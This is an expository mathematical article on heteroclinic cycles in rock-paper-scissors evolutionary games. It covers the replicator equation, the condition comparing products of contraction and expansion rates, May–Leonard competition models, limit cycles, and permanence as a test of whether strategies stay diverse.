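# Heteroclinic cycles in evolutionary games and whether they keep strategies diverse

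## Background: strategy shares, the replicator equation and cycles of saddles

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours become more or less common in a population when the success of each depends on what others do. Classical game theory models a rational player who chooses among strategies, but the evolutionary version, which biologists developed in the 1970s, models a large number of players who each follow one strategy. More successful strategies then spread by inheritance, copying or learning.

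In some of these games no strategy is best. In rock-paper-scissors, the standard example, paper beats rock, scissors beat paper, and rock beats scissors. A population playing such a game may settle into a steady mixture, or it may swing from almost all rock to almost all paper to almost all scissors and back to rock, with each swing more extreme than the last and each pause longer. The path that a population that swings this way approaches is called a heteroclinic cycle. Every strategy keeps coming back, but each becomes so rare between returns that it can easily die out, so the cycle may not keep strategies diverse.

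### Shares, payoffs and the replicator equation

In a population with three strategies, x₁, x₂ and x₃ denote the shares of players who use each one. The shares sum to one, so any two determine the third, and every possible mixture corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each corner is a single-strategy state, where everyone uses the same pure strategy. One strategy is absent along each edge, and all three are present inside the triangle. With four strategies the triangle becomes a tetrahedron, and the general term for these shapes is a simplex.

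A payoff matrix lists how well each strategy does against each other one. Its entry aᵢⱼ is the payoff to a player of strategy i who meets a player of strategy j. The payoff may stand for offspring, money, approval or anything else that helps a strategy to spread. If players meet at random, a player of strategy i can expect πᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ, and the average payoff in the population is π̄ = Σᵢ xᵢπᵢ. The replicator equation is then

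dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄).

A strategy's share grows at a proportional rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Taylor and Jonker (1978) brought this rule into game theory in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. The concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare mutants cannot invade, had until then been purely static, and they wanted a model of change over time to go with it. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that equations of the same form already existed in population genetics and the theory of chemical networks.

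Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and half the population plays rock, 30 percent paper and 20 percent scissors. Rock's average payoff is then 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, paper's is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and scissors' is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The population average is zero, so at that moment paper's share grows at a rate of 30 percent per unit of time, while rock's shrinks at 10 percent and scissors' at 20 percent. As paper spreads, scissors do better, and the ranking of the strategies changes.

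The equation has two common readings outside biology. In one, the shares describe a population of imitators. Each player occasionally compares payoffs with another player chosen at random and, if the other earns more, copies that player's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Players of i and j meet in proportion to xᵢxⱼ, so the net flow from j to i is proportional to xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ). Summing over all j gives xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄), as in the replicator equation. The equation changes if players always copy anyone who earns more, however small the difference. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a strategy then grows when its payoff exceeds the population's median payoff, rather than the mean.

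In the other reading, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the probabilities that a single learner picks each action. Actions that have given high payoffs become more likely, and a strategy with a tiny share is an action that the learner has almost stopped trying. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, presents both readings and notes that the learner's probabilities follow the replicator equation in the limit of frequent play and small adjustments.

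### Payoffs as invasion rates

Only some of the information in a payoff matrix affects how the shares change. Suppose everyone gains an extra k from meeting a player of strategy j, which adds k to every entry in column j. Each strategy's expected payoff then rises by kxⱼ, and so does the average. These increases cancel in the replicator equation, so the shares change exactly as before.

This lets us subtract from each column j its diagonal entry aⱼⱼ, the payoff that strategy j earns against itself. If rock earns 2 against rock, paper earns 5 against it and scissors earn 1, the rock column changes from (2, 5, 1) to (0, 3, −1). The normalised entries are mᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ − aⱼⱼ. When nearly everyone plays j, the average payoff is close to aⱼⱼ and a rare strategy i earns close to aᵢⱼ, so the proportional growth rate of i is close to mᵢⱼ. We call mᵢⱼ the invasion rate of i into a population of j. The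 rare strategy spreads if this rate is positive and declines if it is negative. A three-strategy game has six invasion rates, which completely determine the dynamics under the replicator equation.

Normalising also discards information about how well off players are, so invasion rates describe only which strategies spread. Topaz cautions that a negative invasion rate does not show that players of i do worse against j than among themselves, because that comparison depends on the original diagonal entries, which normalising sets to zero.

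### Saddles and the paths between them

In any game of the rock-paper-scissors type the normalised matrix has the following form, where all the a's and b's are positive numbers:

| Payoff to | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 0 | −a₂ | b₃ |
| paper | b₁ | 0 | −a₃ |
| scissors | −a₁ | b₂ | 0 |

An equilibrium is a mixture at which the shares do not change, which requires all the strategies present to earn the same payoff. Every corner is an equilibrium because only one strategy is present there. This game has one other equilibrium, a coexistence equilibrium inside the triangle, where all three strategies are present.

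At the corner where everyone plays rock, a few added scissors players decline at rate a₁, so the population returns to the corner along the edge between rock and scissors. A few added paper players multiply at rate b₁, so the population moves away along the edge between rock and paper. An equilibrium that attracts from some directions and repels in others is a saddle, and all three corners of this game are saddles. At the rock corner, the rate b₁ at which the next strategy in the loop grows is the expansion rate, and the rate a₁ at which the previous strategy declines is the contraction rate.

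When scissors is absent, paper's payoff exceeds rock's by b₁x₁ + a₂x₂, which is positive at every mixture of the two, so paper's share always rises. If wins and losses all count 1, the difference is exactly 1 and paper's share follows the S-shaped logistic curve, rising slowly near the corners and fastest midway between them. The path tends to the all-paper corner forwards in time and to the all-rock corner backwards in time, without reaching either, so it connects the two saddles. Similar paths lead from paper to scissors and from scissors to rock.

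The three saddles and the three paths connecting them form a heteroclinic cycle, which in this game is the whole boundary of the triangle. Heteroclinic paths join different equilibria, whereas a homoclinic path returns to the equilibrium it left. A population on the boundary can't go round the cycle because it only moves along one edge towards one corner. A population slightly inside the triangle can go round. It follows an edge, slows down near a corner while the next strategy grows from a tiny share, and then follows the next edge. A limit cycle, by contrast, is an isolated closed orbit with a fixed period and no equilibria on it.

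### Why small changes in payoffs do not break the cycle

In most systems of equations, a heteroclinic cycle exists only by coincidence. In the plane, a saddle has one curve along which points flow in and another along which they flow out. A path joins two saddles only if the outgoing curve of one coincides with the incoming curve of the other. A slight change in the equations generally shifts the two curves by different amounts, so the path from the first saddle misses the second.

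Under the replicator equation, the path leaving the all-rock corner along the rock–paper edge always reaches the all-paper corner. The rate of change of a strategy's share contains the share itself as a factor, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. A population that starts on an edge of the triangle therefore stays on that edge, which is called an invariant set. Although the all-paper corner is a saddle in the full triangle, it attracts every mixture of rock and paper on this edge. Small changes in payoffs leave b₁ and a₂ positive, so the path still runs from rock to paper. The same reasoning applies to more than three strategies, where *A New Type of Irregular Motion in a Class of Game Dynamics Systems* uses it to find robust connecting paths on the boundary of the simplex.

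The orbits inside the triangle are much more fragile. In *Population Dynamics from Game Theory* (1980), Zeeman analysed the version of the game in which a win has payoff 1 and a loss has payoff −1. There the product x₁x₂x₃ stays constant, so a population circles the coexistence equilibrium on a closed loop whose size depends on where it started. Zeeman then changed the payoff for a win to 1 + ε. For any nonzero ε, however small, all the closed loops disappear. The population spirals in to the coexistence equilibrium if ε is positive and out towards the boundary if ε is negative. The heteroclinic cycle exists in all of these cases, but whether populations inside the triangle approach it depends on how the contraction rates compare with the expansion rates.

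The cycle's robustness depends on absent strategies staying absent. Hofbauer and Sigmund consider a replicator equation with a small constant flow of immigrants of every type. This flow moves the population inwards from the boundary, so the corners are no longer equilibria and the cycle of saddles disappears. Mutation and experimentation can have the same effect if they bring back lost strategies, and the general term for all three is reintroduction. A different rule of behaviour can also remove the cycle. Under the best response rule, players switch to whatever would do best against the current mixture, even if nobody is using it. The rock-paper-scissors games that have an attracting heteroclinic cycle under the replicator equation have a limit cycle under this rule instead.

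### Origins in ecology and game theory

The first well-known example came from ecology. In 1975 May and Leonard published *Nonlinear Aspects of Competition between Three Species*, a study of the standard Lotka–Volterra competition equations, in which each species' growth slows as its own numbers and those of its rivals increase. Sorin, Zaks and Nepomnyashchy (2026), in *Seasonal Forcing in Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Dynamics*, write the symmetric form of the model as

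du/dt = u(1 − u − αv − βw)
dv/dt = v(1 − v − αw − βu)
dw/dt = w(1 − w − αu − βv)

with β between 0 and 1 and α above 1. Here u, v and w are the densities of the species, not their shares. Each species suffers more from one rival than from its own kind, and less from the other rival. When u is alone at its normal density of 1, a few individuals of v multiply at rate 1 − β, while a few of w die out at rate α − 1. So v replaces u, and by the same arithmetic w replaces v and u replaces w. For a wide range of values May and Leonard found oscillations "of bounded amplitude but ever increasing cycle time".

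This does not happen with two competitors. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1989) note in *On the stabilizing effect of predators and competitors on ecological communities* that the signs of the two invasion rates then determine the outcome. If each species can invade the other, they coexist. If only one can, it takes over, and if neither can, the winner depends on the starting numbers. With three species in a loop, the signs are the same whether the community settles down or cycles ever more slowly, so we have to compare the sizes of the rates to tell which will happen.

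May and Leonard's model of competing species is mathematically essentially the same as a rock-paper-scissors game. When all species have the same basic growth rate, dividing each density by the total turns the competition equations into the replicator equation, apart from a change in speed along each trajectory. In the symmetric model, every winning entry of the normalised payoff matrix is 1 − β and every losing entry is 1 − α. Results about the ecological model therefore carry over to games, although the replicator equation does not track the total number of individuals.

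Zeeman approached the subject through games and noticed that the same equations arose in models of animal conflict and of how molecules might have evolved before life. He wanted to classify games by the pattern of motion they produce and find which features of that pattern survive small changes in the payoffs. He conjectured that three-strategy games fall into 19 stable classes, counting a pattern and its reversal as the same, and that none of these classes contains a periodic orbit. Later work confirmed the count and showed that limit cycles are impossible with three strategies.

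When the boundary attracts, the coexistence equilibrium is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could gain by switching strategies while the others kept theirs. Yet a population that starts anywhere else inside the triangle moves toward the boundary. Hofbauer and Sigmund call this the simplest example in which Nash equilibrium fails to describe where a population goes under the replicator equation.

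### Four meanings of maintaining diversity

Whether a heteroclinic cycle maintains diversity depends on which of four properties one has in mind.

- Positivity: no strategy's share reaches zero in finite time. The replicator equation guarantees this for every game. Payoff differences have some upper limit K, so a share cannot fall faster than exponentially at rate K, and an exponential decline never arrives at zero.
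- Recurrence: every strategy keeps returning to a high share. A population that settles down at a corner lacks this property, and one that approaches the rock-paper-scissors cycle has it.
- Permanence: every strategy's share eventually stays above a fixed positive level, whatever the starting mixture of all strategies. The shares may go on fluctuating as long as they keep clear of zero. Hofbauer and Sigmund explain it as being "proof against extinction through small, rare random shocks".
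- Survival in a finite population: no strategy disappears when the players are a limited number of separate individuals. If players only imitate one another and nothing reintroduces lost strategies, chance eventually removes all but one, so the practical question is how long this takes.

A system can easily have some of these properties without the others. In *Mean values and the nonautonomous May–Leonard equations*, Redheffer (2003) uses the term "partial survival" for the behavior of May and Leonard's model, where at least one species is always well away from zero, but each species in turn comes arbitrarily close to zero. Topaz recounts May and Leonard's remark that if the variables counted discrete individuals, one species would take over after a few cycles and the other two would die out.

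Suppose a strategy's share falls to one in a hundred on the first circuit, one in ten thousand on the second and one in a hundred million on the third, and climbs back above 90 percent after every low. If the lows keep shrinking in this way, positivity and recurrence both hold, but permanence fails because the lows approach zero. In a population of a million, the third low would be a hundredth of one player.

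## Mathematical analysis of three strategies: when the cycle attracts

The heteroclinic cycle exists in every rock-paper-scissors game, but populations inside the triangle approach it only if losses are large enough relative to gains. The exact condition follows from the normalised payoff matrix, with its gains b₁, b₂ and b₃ and its losses a₁, a₂ and a₃. Each index refers to the strategy that nearly everyone is playing, so b₁ and a₁ are the expansion and contraction rates at the all-rock corner, b₂ and a₂ those at the all-paper corner, and b₃ and a₃ those at the all-scissors corner. The expected payoffs are

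π₁ = −a₂x₂ + b₃x₃ (rock)
π₂ = b₁x₁ − a₃x₃ (paper)
π₃ = −a₁x₁ + b₂x₂ (scissors).

### The coexistence equilibrium

At the coexistence equilibrium all three payoffs are equal. This requirement gives two linear equations, and since the shares sum to one, there is exactly one solution:

x₁* = (a₂a₃ + a₃b₂ + b₂b₃)/S
x₂* = (a₁a₃ + a₁b₃ + b₁b₃)/S
x₃* = (a₁a₂ + a₂b₁ + b₁b₂)/S,

where S is the sum of the three numerators. Every term is positive, so the equilibrium always lies inside the triangle. Substituting these shares into any of the payoffs gives the average payoff there, π̄* = (b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃)/S.

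To find out whether a slightly disturbed population returns to this equilibrium, we replace the replicator equation near it by a linear approximation. The matrix of this approximation, the Jacobian J, has two eigenvalues for motion within the triangle, and their real parts are the rates at which small departures grow or shrink. The sum of the eigenvalues is the trace of J and their product is its determinant. Topaz calculates

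tr J = (a₁a₂a₃ − b₁b₂b₃)/S and det J = S x₁*x₂*x₃*.

The determinant is positive, and Topaz shows that the eigenvalues are complex for all positive gains and losses whenever the trace is not zero. Trajectories near the equilibrium therefore spiral outwards if the trace is positive and inwards if it is negative. The equilibrium repels when a₁a₂a₃ > b₁b₂b₃.

If payoffs are normalised so that each strategy earns zero against itself, the trace is −π̄* whatever the other payoffs are. If we treat the three shares as independent variables, the Jacobian is a 3 × 3 matrix with trace −2π̄*. One of its eigenvalues is −π̄*, but it belongs to a direction in which the total of the shares changes, and that total is fixed. The other two eigenvalues therefore add up to −π̄*, so the mixture is stable when its average payoff π̄* is positive.

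If all gains equal b and all losses equal a, each strategy has a share of one third at equilibrium, and the eigenvalues there are (a − b)/6 ± i(a + b)/(2√3). With a = 2 and b = 1, a small deviation from equilibrium grows at rate 1/6 and circles it once in about 7.3 time units, so the deviation more than triples with each circuit.

### Following a population past the saddles

Near the boundary, we can follow a population past one saddle at a time, as Gaunersdorfer (1991) does in *Time Averages for Heteroclinic Attractors*. The linear approximation at the coexistence equilibrium does not apply there.

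Suppose a population has just arrived near the all-rock corner. Scissors, which rock is replacing, still have a moderate share, but paper has only a tiny share ε. Near the corner both change exponentially: paper grows like εe^(b₁t) and scissors shrink like e^(−a₁t). Paper therefore needs a time of about

t₁ = ln(1/ε)/b₁

to become common. In that time scissors fall to about e^(−a₁t₁), which equals ε^(a₁/b₁). If the contraction rate a₁ is larger than the expansion rate b₁, scissors end up rarer than paper was at the start.

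The population then moves along the rock–paper edge. This takes a roughly fixed time, because a tiny share of scissors has almost no effect on the contest between rock and paper. During the crossing the share of scissors changes only by some constant factor. When the population arrives near the all-paper corner, scissors are the rare strategy that grows next and rock is the one in decline, so the same calculation applies with the exponent a₂/b₂. At the all-scissors corner the exponent is a₃/b₃. By the time the population returns to the all-rock corner, paper's share has changed from ε to about

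Cε^ρ, where ρ = (a₁a₂a₃)/(b₁b₂b₃)

and C combines the constant factors from the three crossings. A rule of this kind, which converts the state on one circuit into the state on the next, is a return map (or Poincaré map).

If ρ is greater than 1, Cε^ρ is smaller than ε whenever ε is small enough, whatever the value of C, so each circuit passes closer to the boundary. If ρ is less than 1, a small enough share is larger after each circuit, and the population moves away from the boundary. The heteroclinic cycle therefore attracts when the product of the contraction rates exceeds the product of the expansion rates. The coexistence equilibrium repels under the same condition.

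The condition applies to the whole circuit and need not hold at every corner. Suppose all the gains are 1, while a₁ = 6 and a₂ = a₃ = ½. If paper has a share of 10⁻² near the all-rock corner, scissors fall to about 10⁻¹² there. Rock then falls to about 10⁻⁶ near the all-paper corner, and paper falls to about 10⁻³ near the all-scissors corner. Paper is therefore ten times rarer after one circuit, and the cycle attracts, even though contraction is slower than expansion at two of the three corners.

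Gaunersdorfer also treats populations that change in discrete steps, such as yearly generations. Near a corner, each step multiplies the growing strategy's share by some λ > 1 and the declining strategy's share by some μ < 1. The calculation is the same, with ln λ as the expansion rate and −ln μ as the contraction rate.

### How quickly the stays lengthen

If all losses are 2 and all gains are 1, the exponent of the tiny share doubles at every corner. The table below starts with paper at one in a thousand and omits constant factors.

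| Corner | Next strategy on arrival | Length of stay | Previous strategy on departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| all rock | paper, 10⁻³ | 6.9 | scissors, 10⁻⁶ |
| all paper | scissors, 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | rock, 10⁻¹² |
| all scissors | rock, 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | paper, 10⁻²⁴ |
| all rock again | paper, 10⁻²⁴ | 55.3 | scissors, 10⁻⁴⁸ |

Each stay near the all-rock corner is eight times as long as the previous one. Including the constant factors would change the exponents somewhat, but the exponents would still come ever closer to doubling at each corner. The crossings between corners take about the same time on every circuit, so after a few circuits they make up a negligible part of the total time.

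In general, successive stays need not lengthen by the same factor. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the times spent near the all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors corners, then t₂/t₁ approaches a₁/b₂, t₃/t₂ approaches a₂/b₃, and the ratio of the next all-rock stay to t₃ approaches a₃/b₁. Each ratio compares how fast a strategy declined at one corner with how fast it grows at the next. A stay may therefore be shorter than the one before it, but the product of the three ratios is ρ, so the stay at any given corner lengthens by a factor of ρ per circuit. In the example with a₁ = 6, successive stays last about 4.6, 27.6, 13.8 and 6.9 time units, starting and ending near all-rock.

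Long stays make the timing of the swings sensitive to tiny differences in the starting point. Gaunersdorfer notes that populations with similar starting points may leave a corner at very different times. In the case a = 2, b = 1, a difference of 1 percent in paper's initial share changes the first stay by 0.01 time units, but after four circuits it changes the stay at the same corner by about 41. This is still small relative to the stay, which by then lasts about 28,000 time units. The strategies take over in the same order regardless.

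### Three possible outcomes

The calculations at the coexistence equilibrium and at the boundary lead to the same comparison of products, so three outcomes are possible.

| Comparison | Coexistence equilibrium | Heteroclinic cycle | Other populations with all three strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁a₂a₃ < b₁b₂b₃ | attracts | repels | settle into the mixture |
| a₁a₂a₃ = b₁b₂b₃ | neither | neither | follow closed orbits |
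| a₁a₂a₃ > b₁b₂b₃ | repels | attracts | approach the cycle |

The system is permanent only when the mixture attracts. Permanence requires a single positive level that every share eventually stays above, whatever mix of the three strategies the population starts with. On a closed orbit every share stays above some positive minimum, but that minimum depends on where the population started and can be arbitrarily close to zero.

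The determinant of the normalised payoff matrix is b₁b₂b₃ − a₁a₂a₃, so its sign distinguishes the three cases. Hofbauer and Sigmund cite Zeeman's theorem that four conditions are equivalent in this game: the determinant is positive, the average payoff at the equilibrium is positive, the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances, and the population converges to it from every starting mixture of all three strategies. In other games an equilibrium may attract nearby populations without attracting distant ones.

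When all gains are b and all losses are a, the product of the three shares gives a direct proof of the three outcomes. From the replicator equation,

d ln(x₁x₂x₃)/dt = ½(b − a)[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²].

The bracket is positive everywhere except at the equal mixture. If gains exceed losses, the product therefore rises towards its maximum of 1/27 at the equilibrium. If losses exceed gains, it falls towards zero, its value on the boundary, and if they are equal it stays constant, as in Zeeman's closed orbits. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) uses the same kind of argument for a game in which a win is worth 1 and a loss costs s, where the determinant is 1 − s³. It also warns that a computer may not reproduce the closed orbits correctly without a very carefully chosen numerical method. Small errors at each step can move the calculated population from one orbit to another,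 which looks like a slow spiral.

### Why there are no limit cycles

The results so far describe what happens close to the equilibrium and close to the boundary. They leave open whether a population somewhere between the two could settle into an oscillation with a fixed period. To exclude this, we can rewrite the game in terms of the ratios y = x₂/x₁ and z = x₃/x₁. The proportional growth rate of a ratio is the difference between two payoffs, and all these differences contain the factor x₁. Removing this factor changes the speed of motion but not the path, and gives

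dy/dτ = y(b₁ + a₂y − (a₃ + b₃)z)
dz/dτ = z(−a₁ + (a₂ + b₂)y − b₃z),

where τ is the rescaled time. These are Lotka–Volterra equations for two species, and a limit cycle in the original game would also be a limit cycle here.

Consider a patch of starting points in the plane of y and z, and let every point in it move according to these equations. Area can be measured with a weight that varies from place to place. If we choose the weight y^(p−1)z^(q−1) with p = −b₂b₃/N and q = −a₂a₃/N, where N = a₂a₃ + a₃b₂ + b₂b₃, then the weighted area of every patch changes at the same proportional rate,

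(a₁a₂a₃ − b₁b₂b₃)/N.

Suppose there were a closed orbit. Points inside it would stay inside, so the region it encloses would keep the same weighted area, which is impossible unless the rate is zero. There are therefore no closed orbits when the two products differ. When the products are equal, every orbit except the equilibrium is closed. A limit cycle must be isolated, but these orbits fill the triangle, so none of them is a limit cycle.

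Topaz completes the argument with the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem. In a bounded region of the plane with finitely many equilibria, an orbit can approach only an equilibrium, a closed orbit or a closed chain of equilibria joined by paths. If a₁a₂a₃ > b₁b₂b₃, the coexistence equilibrium repels and there are no closed orbits. A population inside the triangle cannot converge to a single corner, because only paths along the edges end there. Every population that starts with all three strategies therefore approaches the heteroclinic cycle, unless it starts exactly at the coexistence equilibrium.

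Both the area argument and the theorem rely on having only two ratios. With four strategies there are three, and limit cycles become possible.

### Competing species and unequal growth rates

In the symmetric May–Leonard model, the expansion rate at every saddle is 1 − β and the contraction rate is α − 1. The cycle attracts if (α − 1)³ > (1 − β)³, that is, if

α + β > 2.

Sorin and colleagues obtain the same threshold for the coexistence equilibrium, which is stable if α + β < 2. The model has one more dimension than the game because the total density can change. Gaunersdorfer shows that this extra dimension does not affect the exponent of the return map. Near each saddle, the density of the common species returns to its normal level at rate 1, while the two rare species grow or decline as before.

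Barendregt and Thomas (2021), in *Heteroclinic cycling and extinction in May-Leonard models with demographic stochasticity*, simulated a case with competition coefficients of 0.8 and 1.3. The coefficients sum to only slightly more than 2, but the contraction rate, 0.3, is one and a half times the expansion rate, 0.2. Each stay is therefore eventually one and a half times as long as the previous one, and the stays at any one corner lengthen by a factor of about 3.4 per circuit.

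At α + β = 2, the populations follow closed orbits with different periods. Sorin and colleagues calculate the periods for α = 2 and β = 0, which corresponds to rock-paper-scissors with wins and losses of 1. Small orbits around the equilibrium take about 10.9 time units, and the period increases without limit for orbits closer to the boundary. Because a closed orbit can also have a long period, we would have to see the period grow from one circuit to the next as evidence that a heteroclinic cycle attracts.

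All this assumes that the three species have equal growth rates when rare and free of competition. In their 1989 paper, Hofbauer and Sigmund give each species its own growth rate rᵢ but keep its normal density at 1. This multiplies the invasion rate of species i by rᵢ. Each species grows at one saddle and declines at another, so r₁r₂r₃ appears in both products and cancels. The cycle therefore attracts if the product of the three values of αᵢ − 1 is larger than the product of the three values of 1 − βᵢ, whatever the values of rᵢ.

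At the coexistence equilibrium the growth rates do not cancel in this way. The equilibrium may therefore lose its stability at one set of parameters and the heteroclinic cycle gain stability at another, leaving a range in which neither attracts. Sorin and colleagues study such a case:

du/dt = u(γ − u − αv)
dv/dt = v(1 − v − αw)
dw/dt = w(1 − w − αu).

Here the first species has growth rate γ, which is also its normal density. Multiplying the exponents at the three saddles gives

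ρ = (α − 1)(α − γ)(αγ − 1)/γ.

For γ = 0.5, the coexistence equilibrium attracts while α is below 2.24. At 2.24 it becomes unstable and a small stable limit cycle appears around it (a Hopf bifurcation). The heteroclinic cycle starts to attract only when α reaches 2.38, where ρ = 1. Between these two values, the community settles into regular oscillations. When γ = 1, all growth rates are equal and both thresholds are at α = 2, so this range disappears.

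These oscillations keep every species' share well above zero. At α = 2.26 the limit cycle has a period of about 17 time units, and the product of the three species' shares stays above 0.0046. Because the shares sum to one, each species must always make up at least about 1.9 percent of the community. If α is raised above 2.38, the species still replace one another in the same order, but their minimum shares tend to zero.

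Unequal growth rates can also produce more than one limit cycle. Hofbauer and So (1994), in *Multiple limit cycles for three-dimensional Lotka-Volterra equations*, constructed a community of three competitors in which both the boundary and the coexistence equilibrium repel, so a limit cycle must lie between them. A slight change in the parameters can make the equilibrium attract and create a second, smaller limit cycle around it. This inner cycle is unstable and separates populations that approach the equilibrium from those that continue to oscillate. The community is permanent in both cases because the boundary repels.

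### Interactions among three players

Limit cycles can also occur in the replicator equation itself if payoffs depend on more than pairwise meetings. Griffin and Wu (2023), in *Higher Order Dynamics in the Replicator Equation Produce a Limit Cycle*, added payoffs from groups of three to rock-paper-scissors. A rock player who meets two paper players loses as much as against one. If two rock players meet one paper player, they share the loss, and each loses half as much. A rock player who meets two scissors players gains between 1 and 2 times as much as against one. Two rock players who meet one scissors player compete for the gain, so each gains less. If all three strategies meet, nobody gains or loses.

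With these additions, a strategy's payoff is no longer a linear function of the shares. The reduction to two-species Lotka–Volterra equations then fails, and so does the proof that there are no limit cycles. The stability conditions at the equilibrium and at the boundary also no longer coincide. In one of Griffin and Wu's examples, the payoff in a pairwise meeting is −1 for a loss and about 0.63 for a win. A rock player's gain doubles when it meets two scissors players and falls to a quarter when it shares one scissors player with another rock player. Once the group payoffs are included, the contraction rate at each corner is 2 and the expansion rate is about 1.88, so the heteroclinic cycle attracts. The coexistence equilibrium also attracts.

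An unstable limit cycle separates the two outcomes. Populations that start inside it settle into the equal mixture, while those that start outside it approach the boundary. A single large disturbance could therefore switch a population from stable coexistence to ever longer swings. If a win is worth slightly less, the equilibrium repels and all other populations approach the boundary. If a win is worth enough more, the limit cycle disappears and they all settle into the mixture. Griffin and Wu established this pattern numerically for particular payoffs, and other kinds of three-way interaction may behave differently.

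### Assumptions behind the product condition

The analysis assumes that payoffs do not change over time. Sorin and colleagues alternated two seasons, one with closed orbits and one with the stable limit cycle at α = 2.26. Neither season has an attracting heteroclinic cycle on its own. But when the season with closed orbits is long and the other very short, the product of the three shares declines on average from year to year, and populations approach the boundary. When both seasons are long, the fluctuations can become chaotic. Predictions based on conditions averaged over the year, or observed in only one season, may therefore be wrong.

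The condition also depends on the replicator equation. Topaz points out that under any rule that gives strategies with higher payoffs higher proportional growth, populations move in the same direction along the edges and have the same coexistence equilibrium. But the speeds may differ, and the return map depends on them. Knowing which strategy beats which is therefore enough to establish that a cycle exists, but not whether it attracts.

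Players are also assumed to meet at random, so each strategy's payoff depends on its opponents' shares in the whole population. A rare strategy therefore cannot survive by forming clusters or moving away from the strategy that beats it.

The analysis also assumes no mutation. Suppose mutation adds to each share at a small constant rate m. A strategy that declines at rate a then falls only to about m/a, where its losses balance the new arrivals. With a = 2, b = 1 and m = 10⁻⁶, the minimum is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a strategy needs at most about 13 time units to become common again, so the stays stop lengthening. Numerical results in *Dynamics of a linearly-perturbed May-Leonard competition model* (2022) likewise suggest that there are no heteroclinic cycles once small mutation rates are included. Barendregt and Thomas found a similar effect in a model of three groups of neurons that inhibit one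 another in a loop. If inactive neurons can also switch on spontaneously, even at a rate of 10⁻⁵, the activity oscillates with a fixed period.

Finally, the model's population is infinite, so a strategy's share can fall to 10⁻²⁴ and recover. Barendregt and Thomas show that versions of the May–Leonard model with whole individuals can lose species permanently.

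## Mathematical analysis of long-run shares: does an attracting cycle preserve strategies?

In an infinite population, an attracting cycle satisfies positivity and recurrence but not permanence. The population passes closer to every corner on each circuit, so each strategy's peak share approaches 100 percent and its lowest share approaches zero.

The lows shrink very quickly from one circuit to the next, but the circuits also take longer. In the earlier example with losses of 2, gains of 1 and a first stay of 6.9 time units, the strategy that has been declining has a share of about e^(−(T + 6.9)) at the end of each stay, where T is the total time so far. The lows therefore fall exponentially over time.

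### A test for permanence

Peixe, in *Permanence in Polymatrix Replicators*, traces the concept of permanence to a 1979 paper by Schuster, Sigmund and Wolff on how biological macromolecules organise themselves. Permanence is appealing because we can often establish it without knowing exactly what a population will do. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1987), in *Permanence for replicator equations*, point out that many systems are too sensitive to their starting point for long-term prediction. They argue that in some models, where all the orbits end up matters more than whether the system settles down or keeps oscillating.

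Their test uses a quantity P that is zero on the boundary and positive everywhere inside, so it measures distance from the boundary. Let Ψ be the proportional growth rate of P. A population moves inwards when Ψ is positive. In a cycling population, Ψ may be positive near one corner and negative near another, so the test requires only that every path on the boundary has some period over which the average of Ψ is positive. A population just inside the boundary stays close to such a path for that period, so it ends up further from the boundary than it began. If this condition holds, the system is permanent. A quantity P with these properties is called an average Lyapunov function.

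For the replicator equation, a natural choice is a weighted product of the shares,

P = x₁^p₁ x₂^p₂ x₃^p₃,

where the weights p₁, p₂ and p₃ are positive and sum to one. Its proportional growth rate is

Ψ = p₁π₁ + p₂π₂ + p₃π₃ − π̄.

This is the amount by which a newcomer who played the three strategies with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ would out-earn the average player. Jansen showed in 1987 that it is enough to find one set of weights for which Ψ is positive at every boundary equilibrium. Peixe's version of the proof explains why the other boundary points don't have to be checked separately. If a path on the boundary approaches a part with fewer strategies, the argument starts again there. Otherwise, the path's average shares over suitable long periods come close to an equilibrium where Ψ is positive.

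In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibria on the boundary are the three corners. With normalised payoffs π̄ is zero there, so the test requires

p₂b₁ > p₃a₁ (all rock)
p₃b₂ > p₁a₂ (all paper)
p₁b₃ > p₂a₃ (all scissors).

Multiplying the three inequalities cancels the weights and leaves b₁b₂b₃ > a₁a₂a₃. Conversely, suitable weights exist whenever this holds, so the test succeeds exactly when the boundary cycle repels. If the cycle attracts, we can choose weights that reverse all three inequalities, and P then shrinks near every corner.

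The weights matter when the corners differ. Suppose all gains are 1, a₁ = 3 and a₂ = a₃ = ½. Near the all-rock corner, scissors decline three times as fast as paper grows, so the unweighted product of the shares falls. With weights of 0.30 for rock, 0.54 for paper and 0.16 for scissors, the weighted product P grows at rates of 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03 at the all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors corners. The game is therefore permanent. Its populations settle into a mixture of about 17 percent rock, 54 percent paper and 29 percent scissors, so every share eventually stays above any level below 17 percent.

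Hofbauer and Sigmund extend this result to longer loops in which each strategy can invade only the one before it. Such a game is permanent exactly when it has a coexistence equilibrium with a positive average payoff, after normalisation. Other games can fail the test and still be permanent, as in Peixe's model with several groups of players, where no weights satisfy the condition. The test also does not show how high the minimum shares are, and a strategy in a permanent system may still become very rare.

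### Why average shares do not settle down

Average shares over a long period might seem a better guide to diversity than the lows. Let z(T) be the mixture obtained by averaging each strategy's share from time 0 to time T. In a permanent game, z(T) converges to the coexistence equilibrium, even if the shares themselves keep oscillating. The replicator equation implies that

[ln xᵢ(T) − ln xᵢ(0)]/T = πᵢ(z(T)) − (the average of π̄ up to time T).

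If xᵢ stays above some positive level, the left side tends to zero. Every strategy must then earn the same payoff against the average mixture, and only the coexistence equilibrium has this property.

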